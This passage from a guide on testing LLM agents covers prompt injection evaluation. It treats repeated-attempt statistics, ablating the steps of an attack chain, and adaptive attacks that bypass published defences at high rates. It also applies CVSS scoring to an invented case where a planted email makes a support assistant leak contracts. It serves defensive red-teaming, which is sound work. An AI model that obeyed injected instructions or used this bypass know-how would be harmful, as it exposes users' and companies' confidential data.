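The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which show how wrong this assumption can be. The last column is calculated from the rate for one attempt.

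| Attempts | Reported attack success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The gap probably exists because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. After ten attempts, attacks have already succeeded on most of the easy tasks, leaving the hard ones. In an extreme version of the support assistant example, 12 percent of contracts might leak on every attempt and the rest never. The average rate would still be 12 percent, but an attacker who wanted one particular contract would gain nothing by trying 20 times instead of once.

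Attackers can succeed more often when they learn from earlier scenarios. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents at Google DeepMind search for prompt injections in 100 invented scenarios. The agents could share notes and look at one another's best attempts. In one experiment, they attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with up to 150 queries per scenario. They succeeded in 65 percent of the scenarios when they started each one with no saved strategies, and in 95 percent when they could save strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios. The results in the second run therefore depended partly on the scenarios that came before.

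Attempts can also affect one another by accident. A model may become more likely to refuse requests during a long conversation, or a hostile document from one attempt may remain in the search index during the next. The model's supplier may release an update during the test. Some settings make a model give nearly the same answer each time, so 20 repeats may provide little more information than one.

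Testers can reduce these problems by starting a new conversation, restoring the stored data and running the attempts in random order. They should also vary the attack and the target. They will learn more about other emails by sending 100 different ones than by sending ten emails ten times each. To measure directly what a persistent attacker could do, they can allow a fixed number of attempts at each contract and count the contracts that leak at least once.

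### Finding the step that mattered

The with-and-without comparison used for a single support attack can also show which step in a longer chain matters. Testers remove one step, or switch on one defence, and keep everything else the same.

For the contract theft, the testers might first send the same emails without the planted instruction. If contracts still leak, the assistant has a leak that doesn't depend on injection. They could then restore the instruction and give the email program an account that can read only public help pages. If the leaks stop, the attack needed the staff account. In a third run, they could restore the staff account and block emails to new outside addresses.

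The third test can mislead, because the assistant might put the contract in its reply to the attacker instead. Blocking only new addresses would then not stop the leak, and blocking only replies might not stop it either, even though the contract can leak only through one of these two routes. When an attack tree shows two alternatives, testers should block each one separately and then both together.

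Testers also need enough attempts. If 12 of 100 attempts leak data without a defence and 6 of 100 leak data with it, the difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 12 to 6 percent, testers would need about 350 attempts with the defence and 350 without it.

Narisetty and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and gave it the same tasks under three conditions. The adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a necessary and approved step, so that the model that writes Progent's rules would allow it. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three runs.

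| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Email and calendar | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The email and calendar tasks can't show whether Progent stops attacks, since no attack succeeded even without it. The Slack result is also hard to interpret because the agent completed 47.5 percent of its normal tasks without Progent and 20.8 percent with it, and an agent that completes fewer tasks for its user may also complete fewer for an attacker. The banking tasks are better evidence because the agent completed 31.9 percent of its normal tasks in both conditions, while the attack's success rate fell by nine-tenths with Progent.

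The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the disguise made the instruction less forceful, so the agent ignored it more often. If they are right, the result doesn't show that the defence is strong, because the attack was weak. The three runs gave similar results, but they used the same eight user tasks from each group, so this is little evidence of how the attack would do on other tasks. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools on this type of defence.

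### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence may stop every attack in a test because the attacks are older than the defence. An attacker who knows how the defence works can look for a way around it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested this on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the attack success rates in the original papers were near zero.

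The researchers used automated search, trained attack models and human testers to revise each attack in response to its results. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences:

| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
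| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check for changed behaviour | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Fixed attacks succeeded far less often. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2 percent success rate for the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time on the same benchmark.

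These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test and chose the attack they expected to work best against it. They also set no tight limit on computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. A defence that fails these tests might still stop a careless attacker, and they consider detectors useful for this.

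Human testers found a successful attack in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search found one in 69 percent of them. The comparison favours the human testers because it pools their work from a competition with more than 500 participants. It still shows that a company shouldn't treat a failed automated search as evidence that no attack exists.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50 percent of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely broke. The researchers tested fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, which they had picked for being vulnerable, so part of the gap may come from the choice of cases.

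*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an AI attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. In more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a filter in the application's own code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. If the attacks had been independent, the true leak rate would be at most about 0.02 percent. This result also depends on what the test counts as a leak. If the filter and the leak detector search for the same text, both can miss a translated or encoded secret, so testers should use a different method to check a filter's results.

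The most recent results come from Kurakin and colleagues, whose strongest attacker was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows the percentage of the 100 scenarios in which this model found at least one successful injection within 150 queries and within the full limit of 320.

| Model under attack | Within 150 queries | Within 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
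| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99 | 99 |

Three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, found no successful injection against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. A company that tested only with these attackers would have recorded a perfect result. Testing with old attacks can give the same impression. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from a public contest now succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

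The table does not measure the risk to a finished product, because the researchers switched off the defences outside the Gemini models and the attackers received a score after each query showing how close they had come. A stranger who emails the support assistant would get no such score. The injected instructions were also for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and a model might refuse a harmful one. In a separate test on AgentDojo scenarios, with Gemini 3.6 Flash's outside defences switched on, a different attacker succeeded in only 6 of 80 cases within 25 queries.

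Test plans should therefore state what the attacker knows and how long the search can last. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, the adaptive attacker knows the defence's prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds. It cannot reuse what it learns on one page when attacking another. This keeps the cases separate, but it could make a defence look stronger than it would be against a real attacker, judging by the gain from saved strategies in the DeepMind experiment.

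### Scoring severity

Once testers have found a leak, the company needs to decide how urgently to fix it. Many security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the effect on the three security goals enters through this term:

Impact term = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each set to 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high one. For a flaw that stays within one system's security boundary, CVSS multiplies the term by 6.42 and adds an exploitability score of at most about 3.89. This score is higher when the attack is easier, and depends on how close the attacker must be to the system, how complex the attack is, what access it requires, and whether a user has to do something. The table shows the results for the easiest kind of attack.

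| High loss of | Impact term | Impact term × 6.42 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 0.56 | 3.60 | 7.5 |
| Confidentiality and integrity | 0.81 | 5.18 | 9.1 |
| All three | 0.91 | 5.87 | 9.8 |

Each further loss adds less to the score than the one before, but the second can still move a flaw from "high" to "critical", which starts at 9.0. In a blended attack, the tester's decision about whether to count damage along the way can therefore change the flaw's category. The contract theft scores 7.5 if the tester counts only the leaked contract, and 9.1 if the tester adds a high loss of integrity because a stranger controlled the assistant.

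In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) propose a way to score whole attack chains, using a hospital assistant as their example. They count the impact only once, at the attacker's final goal, so that a step shared by several attacks doesn't add to the damage each time. They estimate the exploitability of the earlier steps from similar published vulnerabilities. They use the easiest step's score when the attacker can choose between several steps, and the hardest step's score when the attacker needs all of them.

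In one example chain, an attacker gains control of what reaches the model and then injects instructions to alter medical advice. The first step has five alternatives, with exploitability scores from 2.07 for a stolen access key to 3.89 for a hijacked computer. The attacker would choose the hijacked computer because it is the easiest to exploit. The injection also scores 3.89, so the chain does too. Adding 3.60 for a high loss of integrity gives a final score of 7.5 after rounding.

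Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculate the chain with different defences. Making the injection harder lowers exploitability to 2.22, and securing all five entry routes lowers it to 1.62. Doing both and having a person approve important actions also gives 1.62. They see this as a warning against paying for defences that don't reduce the score further.

That conclusion follows from their rule of scoring a chain by its hardest step, and it doesn't hold for success rates. In the invented example, the chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 multiply to a leak rate of 12 percent. Halving the first chance would halve the leak rate to 6 percent, even though the first step was already the easiest. Under the hardest-step rule, a chain of three difficult steps can score the same as an attack with only one. The method is useful for comparing designs before there is anything to test, but measured success rates are a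 better guide to whether a second defence is worth adding.

Many of the chains in the hospital example score 7.5, including leaks through stolen sessions and copying the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge that equal scores do not mean equal risks, and advise looking at how much each defence changes the score. They also note that CVSS 3.1 cannot directly represent some problems of language models, such as requests that run up costs or agents that call tools in an endless loop.

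CVSS also has no field for how often an attack works. A conventional software flaw can usually be reproduced, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers who get one harmful answer from a model may not know how likely the same prompt is to cause another. The only related setting in CVSS 3.1 is attack complexity, which is either low or high. An injection that works once in 500 emails and one that works every time could both be rated low-complexity, because neither requires special conditions. That may be reasonable if the attacker can send thousands of emails, but it is less so if the company blocks a sender after five suspicious messages.

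A report on the contract theft should therefore give both the severity score and the measured success rate, for example "7.5, with 12 leaks in 100 attempts". It should also state the range of plausible rates, what the attacker knew, the number of tries at each contract and the model version. If the company later replaces the model, the testers would need to run the attack again, because the success rate may change completely even if the severity score stays at 7.5.
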